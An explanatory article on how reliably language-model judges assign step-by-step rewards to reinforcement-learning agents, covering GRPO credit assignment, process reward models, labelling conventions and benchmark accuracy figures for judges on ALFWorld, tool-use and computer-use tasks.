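# How reliably language models assign step-by-step rewards to AI agents

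## Why agents are given rewards for individual steps

A language-model agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as searches, clicks or commands. It reads the result of each action before taking the next, and continues until it finishes or reaches its limit on actions. Developers improve such agents with reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task several times, a program checks which attempts succeeded, and training makes the behaviour in the successful attempts more likely. The program checks each attempt only once, at the end, so the result covers all the agent's actions together. To reward actions separately, some researchers have a second language model label each one as helpful or not.

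### One attempt, step by step

Much of this work uses *ALFWorld*, a text game that Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020) built on a simulator of 120 household rooms. The player gets a goal and a list of the furniture, then acts by typing commands. It sees only what is at its current location, so it usually has to search for objects. Suppose the goal is to put a clean knife in a drawer, and the only knife is dirty and in the sink. In the command format from *LifeMem* (2026), an attempt might run as follows.

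| Step | Command | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | go to sinkbasin 1 | There is a fork and a knife in the sink. |
| 2 | clean knife 1 with sinkbasin 1 | Nothing happens. |
| 3 | take knife 1 from sinkbasin 1 | The agent now holds the knife. |
| 4 | clean knife 1 with sinkbasin 1 | The knife is clean. |
| 5 | inventory | The agent is carrying knife 1. |
| 6 | go to drawer 1 | The drawer is open and empty. |
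| 7 | move knife 1 to drawer 1 | The knife is in the drawer. The task is complete. |

Step 2 is a mistake because the agent has to pick up the knife before it can wash it. Steps 3 and 4 repair the mistake. Step 5 is useless because the agent only learns that it is holding the knife it has just washed.

Each row is one *step*. A step usually also includes a line or two of reasoning, which current agents write before each command, as in the ALFWorld records that *SEED* (2026) reproduces. The *trajectory* is the goal, the steps and the game's replies. The *policy* is the model in training, which chooses the commands. The *outcome reward* is a single number given at the end, here 1 if a clean knife is in the drawer and 0 otherwise.

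Agents do make mistakes like step 2, and they do not always recover. *ReAct* (2022) includes the log of an agent that found a knife, picked it up and then tried to wash it while standing at a countertop, but nothing happened. The agent went round the countertops repeating the same few commands until the log ended.

### What a single reward at the end teaches

The training method that matters most here is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics. The policy makes a group of attempts at the same task, and each attempt *i* gets a reward $r_i$. Its *advantage* is

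$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and the standard deviation run over the group. Every token (word fragment) that the policy wrote in attempt *i* then receives the same $A_i$. A positive advantage raises the probability of those tokens and a negative one lowers it, within limits on how far one update can move the policy.

In an example with four attempts at the knife task, attempt A is the one in the table. Attempt B does the same job in five steps, without the failed wash and the inventory check. In attempt C, the agent searches two countertops, finds the knife in the sink, picks it up, puts it in the drawer unwashed and then wanders until it runs out of moves. In attempt D, it never finds the knife. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1.

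All seven steps of attempt A receive +1, including the command that failed at step 2, the one that worked at step 4, and the inventory check. In attempt C, the agent found the knife, which was the hardest part of the task, but that step receives −1, the same as the mistake at the drawer. If all four attempts had failed, every advantage would have been zero and the policy would have learned nothing from the group.

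*Credit assignment* is the problem of working out which steps contributed to success or failure. *TRIAGE* (2026), which proposes a judge-based remedy, gives some idea of how often plain GRPO gets this wrong. Two annotators sorted 135 steps from 18 logged trajectories by the part each step had played. They found 35 steps in successful attempts that did harm or repeated earlier work for no gain, and 21 steps in failed attempts that were useful exploration. For these 56 steps, about 41% of the total, the outcome would have pushed training in the wrong direction. The sample is small, and twelve of the trajectories came from a question-answering task, so the exact share means little, but the problem is clearly not confined to contrived examples.

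Repeated attempts correct part of the problem. An agent has to find the knife to succeed, so over many groups that step appears more often in successful attempts and its average credit becomes positive. This takes many attempts, and more when trajectories are longer. The failed wash is harder to eliminate. If agents that make this mistake succeed as often as agents that don't, its average advantage is zero, so the outcome reward does not discourage it.

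### Where step rewards come from

A *step reward* is a reward for a single step. The several ways to obtain one differ mostly in who or what determines the reward.

Step rewards first took hold in mathematics, where a solution is a series of written lines and a competent reader can check each one. Uesato and colleagues found in 2022 that, on grade-school problems, supervising the steps and supervising only the answers led to similar final performance. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used harder problems and far more labels. Human annotators marked lines as positive, negative or neutral, with supervision stopping at the first wrong line, and produced 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. A scoring model trained on these labels was better at picking correct solutions out of many candidates than one trained on final answers alone. The study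 did not train the model that wrote the solutions. *DeepSeekMath* did, using a version of GRPO in which a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards of its own step and all later ones.

Human labels for individual steps are expensive. Lightman and colleagues found human feedback too costly for their controlled comparisons, so they used their largest scoring model as the labeller instead. *ScalePRM* (2025) calls expert annotation prohibitively expensive at scale. Agents raise the cost further because each new environment needs fresh labels from people who understand it. It is also less obvious what annotators should mark in agent tasks. Xi, Liao and colleagues argue in *AgentPRM* (2025) that actions in these tasks have no clear-cut correctness. For example, an agent that clicks the wrong button on a website can often press "back".

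**Repeated continuations.** A computer can estimate the worth of a step by playing on from it. To score step 3 of the knife attempt, one returns the game to the moment after the agent picked up the knife, lets the policy finish the task several times from there, and looks at the results. In the common version that Xi and colleagues describe, the estimate is

$$\hat{Q}(s_t, a_t) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if at least one continuation succeeds} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

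where $s_t$ is the situation before the step and $a_t$ is the step itself. This needs no human, but the attempts pile up quickly. With eight continuations per step, labelling the seven steps of attempt A takes 56 further runs of the game. One also needs an environment that can go back to an earlier moment, which is easy with a text game and much less so with a live website.

Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, avoids rewinding by having the policy play each ALFWorld task many times from the start. He then averages the results of all attempts that took the same action in the same situation. Each round of training uses 10,000 attempts. The method depends on situations recurring, which they rarely do in open-ended text.

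**Rewards derived from outcome training.** Another approach squeezes step rewards out of the outcomes themselves. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, train a second model on pairs of attempts, one better and one worse, so that it comes to favour the better one. The reward for a step is

$$r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(a_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t)}$$

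Here $\pi_\phi(a_t)$ is the probability that the second model gives to the step, $\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t)$ is the probability under the previous version of the policy, and $\beta$ scales the reward. If winning attempts tend to include a wash at the sink and losing ones do not, the second model should learn to give washing a higher probability than the old policy did, so the step gets a positive reward. This method needs no step labels or extra attempts, but it requires training a second language model alongside the first. The training signal for each step still comes only from which whole attempts did better.

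A **process reward model** is a model trained specifically to score intermediate steps. Any of the methods above can supply the labels it learns from. Choudhury fits his to the averaged results of the policy's own attempts, while *PRO-Step* (2026), which deals with agents that search for information before answering, relies on labels written by another language model. Once trained, a process reward model takes little compute to run, and the one built by Lightman and colleagues grades a whole solution in a single pass. Most of the work goes into labeling and training, and some of it has to be repeated. The model has learned from one policy's attempts, and as training changes that policy, its new attempts increasingly differ from the old ones, so Choudhury retrains his model in every round.

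**Prompted judges** are general-purpose language models that label steps without being trained to do so. The model is given the task, the steps, and written instructions on what counts as a good step, and it returns a label for each. *TRIAGE* uses a judge with 8 billion parameters, which is given up to five steps before and five steps after the one in question but not the final result. The judge sorts the step into one of four classes: decisive progress, useful exploration, no progress, or regression. Each class carries a fixed bonus or penalty, which *TRIAGE* multiplies by a small weight and adds to the GRPO advantage, so the outcome still has much more influence than the judge. With the weight used for ALFWorld, the advantage for a regression in a successful attempt falls from +1 to +0.9, and the advantage for a useful search in a failed attempt rises from −1 to −0.9, before a final rescaling.

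Such a judge needs no labeled training data, and moving it to a new environment may take little more than a new prompt. But it adds computing time during training because it has to evaluate every step of every attempt. An update based on 128 attempts of 20 steps each requires 2,560 calls, and a judge that reasons before answering writes a paragraph or more in each. The finished agent runs without the judge.

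**Decision models.** These remove most of the writing. A decision model takes a question and a fixed set of options and returns a probability for each option. Geuter, Cheng and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Releasing the Inner Jev*, show how to get this behaviour from an ordinary open model. The prompt lists the options as A, B, C and so on. The model reads the prompt once, and instead of letting it write an answer, one takes the internal scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ that it assigns to the option letters as the next token and converts them into probabilities:

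$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

A language model asked whether step 2 helped to achieve the goal might assign a probability of 0.1 to "yes", and that probability can be used directly as the step's score.

Decision models save a lot of money. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) reports that 5,082 requests to Jev, a commercial decision model, cost $0.45 when it was choosing moves in ALFWorld. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) paid $22 to $30 per training run to have Jev score every step of a policy being trained on ALFWorld and a simulated web shop. They also found that two other decision models cost 28% to 43% less per score than the general-purpose models they were built on, when given the same question.

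A developer can use a judge to label every step an agent takes for a few tens of dollars, without annotators or thousands of replayed games. But a judge of either kind, prompted or decision model, only reads a record of what happened. It may reward the failed wash at step 2 because washing the knife is part of the task, or mark down the search in attempt C because the attempt ended badly. Whether the labels are worth the money depends on how often they are wrong and how much the wrong ones affect the agent that learns from them.

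## What makes a step label right or wrong

A label on a step can mean at least five things: that the step was correct given what the agent knew at the time, that it moved the task forward, that it turned out to help, that success is now likely, or that it played a certain role, such as exploring. All five meanings lead to the same label for the successful wash at step 4 of the knife attempt, but not for other steps. Where the labels differ, a judge that uses one meaning will disagree with a reference that uses another, and the disagreement will be counted as the judge's error when accuracy is measured.

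Four moments in the household game serve as examples. In the first, the agent opens a drawer that could well hold a knife and finds nothing. In the second, it looks in the same drawer again. In the third, it tries to wash a knife it has not picked up, then picks it up and washes it, as in attempt A. In the fourth, it picks up the knife, as in attempt C, but later fails because it puts the knife away unwashed.

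| What the label claims | Search that finds nothing | Harmless repetition | Mistake later repaired | Sound step in a doomed attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The step was correct given what the agent knew | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| It moved the task forward | Only if ruling out a drawer counts | No | No | Yes |
| It helped in hindsight | No, the knife was elsewhere | No | Only if the failure taught the agent to pick up the knife | No, nothing came of it |
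| Success is now likely | Yes, for a capable agent | Yes, for a capable agent | Yes, if the agent usually recovers | Yes, if the agent usually remembers to wash |
| It played a role | Exploration | Regression | No progress | Decisive progress |

The fourth claim is the most lenient, because a capable agent will probably still succeed after any of these steps, including the useless one. Hindsight is the harshest, and its labels depend on luck. Two agents that open equally promising drawers get different labels if only one drawer holds the knife. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) computes this kind of credit by adding the actual outcome to the model's prompt and estimating how probable each action is given that outcome. Actions that become more probable gain credit.

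### Correct, neutral and incorrect steps

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains human labels for all 8,509 steps of 1,000 trajectories. The tasks come from four existing test sets, with 50 from each. HotpotQA has questions that need facts from several Wikipedia pages, GAIA has research questions that call for web searches and files, BFCL tests sequences of function calls, and τ²-Bench simulates customer service under a company's rules. Five models, ranging widely in strength from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 to GPT-5, attempted each task.

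Annotators gave each step one of three labels:

- **+1**: the step is correct and clearly advances the task. Noticing an earlier error and fixing it also counts.
- **0**: the step is reasonable but has little or no clear effect, such as opening a valid web address that returns an error.
- **−1**: the step is wrong or harmful. The agent misreads a result, invents evidence, breaks a rule or repeats a failed action without changing its approach.

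A +1 therefore means both that the step was correct and that it moved the task forward. A sensible search that finds nothing usually gets 0. Repeated steps get 0 at first and −1 if the agent keeps repeating them. The boundaries between these labels are hard to draw, and Fan and colleagues list this difficulty among the common sources of judges' errors. Another round of searching can be acceptable exploration (0), wasted effort (−1) or a necessary part of an exhaustive search (+1).

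They also adopted the rule that once a step is wrong, every later step that depends on it gets −1 too, until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something unaffected by it. If a customer-service agent misreads a ticket as refundable, then calculates the refund correctly and reports it politely, all three steps get −1. The rule prevents competent work based on a mistake from earning credit, and it gives annotators a single answer where they might otherwise disagree. In mathematics, *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) avoids the problem by labelling only the position of the first error, on the grounds that what counts as "correct" may become ambiguous after that.

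Judges must avoid hindsight and assess each step on the information available at that point, but under this rule they must also penalize a calculation that was faultless given what the agent believed. One early error can therefore turn most of a trajectory negative, which must account for part of the difference on GAIA, where 62.6% of steps in failed attempts are labeled −1, compared with 12.4% in successful ones. The rule also makes agents that give up early look better. The smallest Qwen3 model succeeded least often but had a relatively high share of good steps, because it stopped before many bad ones could accumulate. A judge that misses the first mistake may also mislabel every step that depends on it.

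Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) chose the opposite convention in *SeekJudge*, for which people labeled 5,634 steps by agents operating computers and phones. A step is wrong only if it harms the final result or a later step uses its wrong result, so a detour from which the agent recovers counts as correct. People labeled about 500 steps as errors, roughly one in ten, compared with around a third in the data of Fan and colleagues. The agents and tasks also differ, so the convention explains only some of that gap. The judge that Wan and colleagues built, which sorts steps into nine classes, doesn't fully match the human rule either. It counts a pointless repetition as an error, while the human rule, read literally, counts a harmless repetition as correct.

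*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a scoring scheme that is about as generous as possible to sound steps in failed attempts. It scores each attempt against separate criteria, written so that one early failure does not lose the agent points on all the others. It also excuses failures outside the agent's control. For example, an agent that finds the right product and then hits a login wall gets full marks for its process, even though the user gets nothing.

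I see no way to call one of these conventions correct in general.

The choice has practical effects, though. When Fan and colleagues dropped their rule, two of three judges became worse at picking the best of eight attempts at a task, and one became better.

### Roles

*TRIAGE* sorts steps by what they change. Decisive progress changes the state of the task in a way the checking program can verify, such as taking the target object or buying the right item. Useful exploration changes only what the agent knows, such as opening a container for the first time. A no-progress step changes neither and does no harm, like a second click on "buy now" after the purchase has gone through. Regression covers steps that damage the state of the task and steps that repeat something without giving the agent new information.

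The last definition puts a wrong purchase in the same class as a second look into an empty drawer, and penalizes both five times as heavily as a step that makes no progress. The reason is apparent in the logs of one successful attempt, where an agent told to put a cool apple in the bin examined the same fridge fifteen times in a row. The annotators marked 20 of its 34 steps as regression. A label based on the chance of success would hardly penalize any of those looks, because they changed nothing in the kitchen and only used up moves.

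Roles also help with failed attempts. A shopping agent looking for a non-slip desk clicked on a Christmas kitchen mat, searched twice more, then went back to the mat and bought it. The annotators marked the two new searches as exploration and every click on the mat as regression, including clicks that chose the requested size and colour. Those clicks would have been decisive progress on the right product, so the labels here also depend on an earlier mistake, even though no explicit rule requires it.

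It is difficult to keep hindsight out of step labels. Under the definitions in *TRIAGE*, opening a container is exploration. The annotators labeled opening a fridge as exploration when the apple was not inside, but they labeled opening a cabinet as decisive progress when it contained the toilet paper the agent needed. The judge labeled opening the cabinet as exploration and was marked wrong, although its answer fits the written definition better.

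### Promise, progress and repeated continuations

Xi and colleagues start from the chance of success instead. The *promise* of a step, written $Q_t$ here, is the expected final reward if the policy plays on from there. Its *progress* is

$$\text{progress}_t = Q_t - \bar{Q}_t$$

where $\bar{Q}_t$ is the average promise of the actions the policy might have chosen at that point. If actions have predictable effects and the only reward comes at the end, progress is simply the change in promise since the previous step.

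Suppose the policy succeeds in 80% of games once it has reached the sink, in 90% once it holds the knife, and in 30% once it has put the knife away dirty. In attempt C, picking up the knife earns +0.1 and putting it away earns −0.6, although both steps belong to the same failed attempt. The failed wash in attempt A leaves the chance of success at about 80%, so its promise is high and its progress is roughly zero. Xi and colleagues describe an agent that has to leave a web page to log in before it can post a comment there. Leaving brings the agent closer to success even though it moves away from the page.

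The usual way to estimate these chances is by repeated continuations. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) credits the idea to two earlier projects, Math-Shepherd and MiPS, and uses the share of continuations that succeed:

$$c_t = \frac{\text{successful continuations from step } t}{\text{all continuations from step } t}$$

The alternative, which labels a step good if any continuation succeeds, is very lenient. If the policy recovers from a bad step one time in five, at least one of eight continuations will succeed 83% of the time, and the bad step will be labeled good. On a hard task, the same method can label good steps bad. If the policy succeeds from a good step only one time in twenty, all eight continuations will fail 66% of the time, and the step will be labeled bad.

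Using the share of continuations that succeed avoids the all-or-nothing cut-off, but the share is a noisy estimate, as *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) points out. If the true chance of success is 50% and eight continuations are run, there is a 29% chance that either two or fewer or six or more will succeed.

More continuations reduce the noise, but the labels still depend on the policy. The evidence comes from mathematics. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, compared labels that count a step as right if any continuation from it succeeds with human labels collected by Lightman and colleagues. Across seven models, the two agreed on only 61% to 67% of steps, and larger models did no better than small ones. A wrong step often got a good label because the model corrected the error later. When a second language model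 discarded continuations that succeeded by revising that step, agreement rose to between 67% and 71%.

*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found both kinds of error on 3,400 solutions with human labels. Continuations placed the first mistake too early mainly on questions that the continuing model usually got wrong, because it failed even from a correct start. For the stronger models, continuations placed it too late mainly on questions the model usually got right, because it could still recover for a while after the mistake.

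Xie and colleagues treat all this as label noise because they hold that a step's correctness should not depend on who continues from it. That is reasonable for a line of algebra. But if the label is supposed to give the current policy's chance of success, a high score is accurate for a mistake that the policy reliably repairs. This second reading makes sense for training an agent, since a mistake the agent always repairs adds only a few moves. However, the same step may deserve a different score once training changes the policy.

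### How far people agree

Two annotators labelled each trajectory for Fan and colleagues, and they chose the same label on 89.1% of steps. Raw agreement of this kind can mislead when one label is much more common than the others. In *Grounding LLM Agents in Business Processes* (2026), two annotators agreed on whether to keep or reject 250 of 251 test queries, but they kept nearly all of them, so they would have agreed almost as often by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

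$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both annotators assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the queries, 99.6% agreement yields a kappa of only 0.665.

For the agent steps, kappa is 0.767, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 53% of them. Values in this range count as "substantial" on a common scale, which *Seeing is not Enough* (2026) applies to its own kappa of 0.72. The uneven mix of labels also affects judges' scores, since roughly six in ten steps in the benchmark are +1 and a judge could score about 60% by approving everything.

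Annotators struggled with the more complex tasks in pilot studies, so Fan and colleagues gave them official solutions and suggested labels from three language models, and told them to check each step themselves. The final labels match those of the individual models on only 66.9% to 72.1% of steps, so the annotators did not simply copy them. To test whether the suggestions had influenced the annotators, a separate group relabelled 100 of the trajectories without seeing the models' suggestions, and matched the original labels on 84.06% of steps.

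Fan and colleagues conclude that the suggestions made the work easier more than they biased it, but the figures don't establish this. The fresh annotators were compared with labels that two people had already discussed and agreed on. Those should be easier to match than one person's first attempt, yet the fresh annotators reached only 84%, five points below the original annotators' 89.1%. The shared suggestions probably made the original annotators agree more often, but the comparison cannot show whether they made the labels more accurate. The 84% is the fairer human figure to compare with a judge's score, because the judge also labels without suggestions and is measured against the agreed labels. The best judge in the study is already close, at 81.6%.

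Annotators agree more when the questions are narrower. In *ClawTrack* (2026), three experts scored 50 turns using criteria written for each task, with a kappa of 0.874. The annotators for *TRIAGE*, who had only four general roles to guide them, agreed on 88.1% of 135 steps, and a senior colleague settled the rest. The step labels of Wan and colleagues have no human agreement figure to compare a judge with, but an independent expert who judged whole trajectories from a set chosen to be hard matched 80.9% of the final verdicts.

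### When the reference is another language model

Human labels are scarce, so researchers sometimes compare a judge with a stronger language model. "Accuracy" then means agreement with that model, and strong models do not agree closely with each other. *BenchTrace* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mark the important failures in agents' attempts at six kinds of task. Their agreement on where the failures were ranged from 0.51 to 0.73 on the F1 scale, where 1 is a perfect match. Kappa for the kind of failure ranged from 0.23 to 0.64, and human experts had to resolve the conflicts. People and models can also disagree widely. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) compared one person's labels for the function of 56 steps with those of GPT-OSS-120B, and kappa was 0.22 for planning and 0.11 for grounding.

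A judge's rate of agreement with a reference model can be a poor guide to its accuracy. Suppose each step is either good or bad, the reference labels 70% of steps correctly, and the judge agrees with it on 90%. The judge's accuracy could be anywhere from 60%, if it disagrees only where the reference is right, to 80%, if it disagrees only where the reference is wrong. A judge that was always right would agree with the reference on only 70% of steps, while one that copied the reference would agree on 100% and be right on 70%.

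## How accurately judges label steps and find the first mistake

A judge that approved every step would be about 60% accurate on the steps that Fan and colleagues collected, so a judge's accuracy means little without knowing how many of the steps were good.

### Measuring a judge

Suppose people have labelled the steps of three short attempts as good or bad, and a judge has labelled the same ten steps.

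| Attempt | Labels from | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | People | good | good | bad | bad |
| X | Judge | good | good | good | bad |
| Y | People | good | good | good | – |
| Y | Judge | good | good | good | – |
| Z | People | good | bad | good | – |
| Z | Judge | good | bad | bad | – |

*Step accuracy* is the share of steps on which the judge's label matches the human label, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The judge passed one of the three steps that people labeled bad (in attempt X), so its *false positive rate* is 33%. It rejected one of the seven steps that people labeled good (in attempt Z), so its *false negative rate* is 14%.

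*First-error accuracy* is the share of attempts, rather than steps, on which the judge and people agree about where the first mistake is. In attempt X, people put the first mistake at step 3 and the judge puts it at step 4, so they disagree. In attempt Z, both put it at step 2, so they agree, and the judge's later error doesn't affect the result. In attempt Y, neither finds a mistake, which also counts as agreement. The judge agrees with people on two of the three attempts, or 67%.

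*Macro-F1* gives a rare label as much weight as a common one. For each label, one computes

$$F_1 = \frac{2c}{m+n}$$

where $m$ is the number of steps to which the judge gives that label, $n$ is the number to which people give it, and $c$ is the number on which both do. This comes to 0.86 for "good" and 0.67 for "bad", and macro-F1 is their average, 0.76.

The *discrimination index* $J$ compares how the judge treats good and bad steps. If it passes a share $a$ of the good steps and a share $b$ of the bad ones, then

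$$J = a - b$$

which is 6/7 − 1/3 = 0.52 in the example. A judge that approves everything has a $J$ of 0, and so does one that labels steps at random.

Step accuracy depends on the same two shares, but also on the share $g$ of steps that are good:

$$\text{accuracy} = g\,a + (1-g)(1-b)$$

A hypothetical judge passes 90% of good steps and 40% of bad ones, and labels the steps in two sets of attempts, one from a competent agent and one from a poor agent.

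| | 80% of steps are good | 30% of steps are good |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's accuracy | 84% | 69% |
| Accuracy of approving everything | 80% | 30% |
| Accuracy of rejecting everything | 20% | 70% |
| Share of approved steps that are good | 90% | 49% |
| $J$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |

On the competent agent's steps, the judge scores only four points higher than a program that approves everything, and on the poor agent's steps, it scores one point lower than a program that rejects everything. The judge tells good steps from bad ones equally well in both cases, as the constant $J$ shows.

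When most steps are bad, half of the judge's approvals can go to bad steps, and $J$ doesn't reflect this. $J$ also needs exactly two labels, so anyone who uses it on a three-label scheme has to decide whether a neutral step counts as good or bad.

### Twenty judges on the same steps

Fan and colleagues gave 20 models the same instructions and 1,000 trajectories, and compared the models' labels (+1, 0 or −1) with the annotators'. The models date from early 2026 or before. The table shows some of them.

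| Judge | Step accuracy | First-error accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, with reasoning | 81.6% | 65.8% |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, minimal reasoning | 78.3% | 55.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5, with reasoning | 75.9% | 62.4% |
| Kimi-K2.5, without reasoning | 71.4% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5.2-Chat | 74.8% | 61.1% |
| GPT-5.2-Thinking | 71.0% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 | 68.5% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 63.2% | 46.0% |
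| Qwen3-8B, without reasoning | 57.1% | 40.7% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 58.9% | 44.4% |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B-Instruct | 54.4% | 42.1% |

Seven of the 20 judges scored below 60% in step accuracy, which is no better than approving every step. All seven are open models that a small research group might run on its own machines.

Fan and colleagues name Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 as the best open-source judge and conclude that open models lag behind proprietary ones. But they group Kimi-K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 with the API-based models, even though both have public weights. If those two are counted as open, the best open judge is Kimi-K2.5 at 75.9%, and the gap shrinks from 13 points to about six.

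Larger models did better within each family. Step accuracy for the Llama models rose from 35.3% at 3 billion parameters to 52.3% at 8 billion and 54.4% at 70 billion. But a newer model can beat an older, larger one. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 scored higher than the earlier Qwen3-8B, which is twice its size, when neither reasoned before answering. Its first-error accuracy was even half a point higher than that of the 30-billion-parameter model of its own generation.

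Reasoning before answering usually helped, and for several models it helped more with finding the first mistake than with labelling steps in general. Gemini gained 3 points in step accuracy and 11 in first-error accuracy. GPT-5.2 was the exception, as its chat version beat its reasoning version by almost 4 points on both measures. The chat version's lead came from the two task sets with long exchanges between the agent and a user or a set of tools. Fan and colleagues suspect that OpenAI tuned the chat version for dialogue, but did not test this.

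Judges that label steps more accurately also tend to find the first mistake more often, with a correlation of 0.90 across models. First-error accuracy is nearly always lower than step-label accuracy, by 16 points for the best judge. The smallest Llama model is an exception, with 37.5% first-error accuracy and 35.3% step-label accuracy. When measuring first-error accuracy, a judge's answer also counts as correct if neither the judge nor the annotators mark an error, so even a poor judge can score on attempts without mistakes.

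Fan and colleagues analyzed the mistakes of the best judge and of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking and found that both gave +1 too often. The smaller model did so more, which explains most of its lower accuracy. Both had the most trouble with neutral steps, and when they mislabeled one, they usually gave it +1. Such a judge would reward an agent for restating its plan or for opening a page that returns an error. This leniency reduces accuracy only slightly on a benchmark where most steps are good, but it would reduce it more on an untrained agent's attempts.

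### Choosing between two actions

A judge may be too lenient overall and still pick the better of two actions. *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 984 cases from four existing sets of tool-use tasks. In each case, the judge sees the agent's history, a description of the tools and two actions, one correct and one plausible but wrong, and has to choose between them. Random guessing gives 50%, so the scores are not comparable with step accuracy.

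The researchers produced the wrong actions in two ways. In some cases, they followed a known correct solution up to a certain step, asked a model for the next action, and kept that action if it differed from the solution. In others, they let an agent attempt the whole task, and when it failed, a language model identified the first wrong step and wrote a correction. Three models (GPT-5, Gemini-3-flash and Claude-4.5-haiku) then checked whether the supposedly correct action was better. The researchers kept a case if all three agreed, dropped it if all three disagreed, and had people review some of the rest. In a sample of 100 cases that the models had checked, people agreed with the verdict on 96.

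| Judge | GTA | ToolTalk | BFCL | ToolSandbox | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5-haiku | 91.5% | 93.0% | 45.9% | 70.0% | 75.1% |
| GPT-5 | 87.3% | 82.5% | 44.1% | 83.7% | 74.4% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 90.1% | 86.7% | 40.8% | 75.3% | 73.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.6% | 80.1% | 35.2% | 62.1% | 63.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 63.5% | 66.2% | 30.1% | 37.8% | 49.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained with GRPO | 84.7% | 73.3% | 86.4% | 70.0% | 78.6% |

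The BFCL column is odd because all the prompted judges in the table chose the wrong action more than half the time, which requires a consistent preference for wrong actions. An example from Li and colleagues suggests how this can happen. A user asks the agent to copy some files into a folder. The wrong action is a copy command with the full file paths, which looks like exactly what the user wanted. But this tool only copies within the current directory, so the correct action is to change directory first, which seems unrelated to copying.

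It is also odd that GPT-5 and Claude-4.5-haiku did so badly on cases they had helped approve. The approval question asked whether one particular action was better than the other, while the test shuffled the two, so the models may have gone along with the suggested answer during approval. If so, some BFCL labels could be wrong. The 96% agreement would not rule that out, because it covers all four sets together.

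The last row of the table shows a trained judge. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO to pick the correct action, using parts of BFCL and ToolSandbox, and tested it on the remaining cases and on the two other sets. Its average is higher than that of every prompted judge, but the lead comes entirely from BFCL. Over the other three sets it averages 76%, against about 84% or 85% for the three commercial models. Some of the improvement did carry over to the two sets it wasn't trained on, with gains of 21 points on GTA and 7 on ToolTalk.

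Versions trained to imitate labelled examples did worse on those two unfamiliar sets than the untrained model. Four process reward models built for mathematics or web browsing averaged between 49% and 53%, roughly chance, so a model that judges one kind of step well can evidently be useless for another.

A judge's accuracy on such pairs seems to predict how useful it is in practice. Li and colleagues used various judges to guide a search over eight candidates on GTA and BFCL, and the more accurate judges produced larger gains. Judges with accuracy below 50% often made the agent perform worse than it did with no judge.

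The connection was weaker when Fan and colleagues had judges pick the best of eight complete attempts at each GAIA task. The judges first discarded attempts they thought had failed, then used their step labels to choose among the rest. DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking picked a successful attempt for 64.2% of tasks and Gemini-3-Flash-Preview for 58.5%, although Gemini had the higher step accuracy. The percentages suggest a total of 53 tasks, which would make the difference only three tasks.

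### Computer use

Agents that operate a desktop are harder to judge in one respect, because their records consist largely of screenshots. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 67,264 human labels on such records. They divided 305 tasks into 2,814 subgoals, about nine per task, which the agent has to complete in order. For every step, annotators recorded which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress on it, and whether the step completed it. Some subgoals are impossible, for example because the menu option the agent is supposed to select does not exist.

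The judges were three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, a model family from 2026. Each judge received a whole trajectory in one request, including up to several hundred screenshots. The Claude, Gemini and open models that the team tried could not handle requests that large. To measure how reliably humans label steps, a reviewer labelled the same steps as the annotator before seeing the annotator's answers.

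| Macro-F1 | Which subgoal | Feasible | Progress | Completed | Cost for all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewer | 98.4% | 91.6% | 94.1% | 97.6% | – |
| GPT-5.6-Sol (largest) | 97.0% | 61.9% | 74.7% | 94.3% | $250 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 97.6% | 62.0% | 69.2% | 94.8% | $155 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna (smallest) | 97.7% | 58.9% | 52.8% | 93.3% | $15 |

The judges in the table used their highest reasoning setting. They are nearly as reliable as people at recognising what the agent is trying to do and whether it has finished. They are much worse at deciding whether a step made progress, the question most similar to a step reward. The scores are slightly too high because each question is scored only on steps where the judge got the previous question right.

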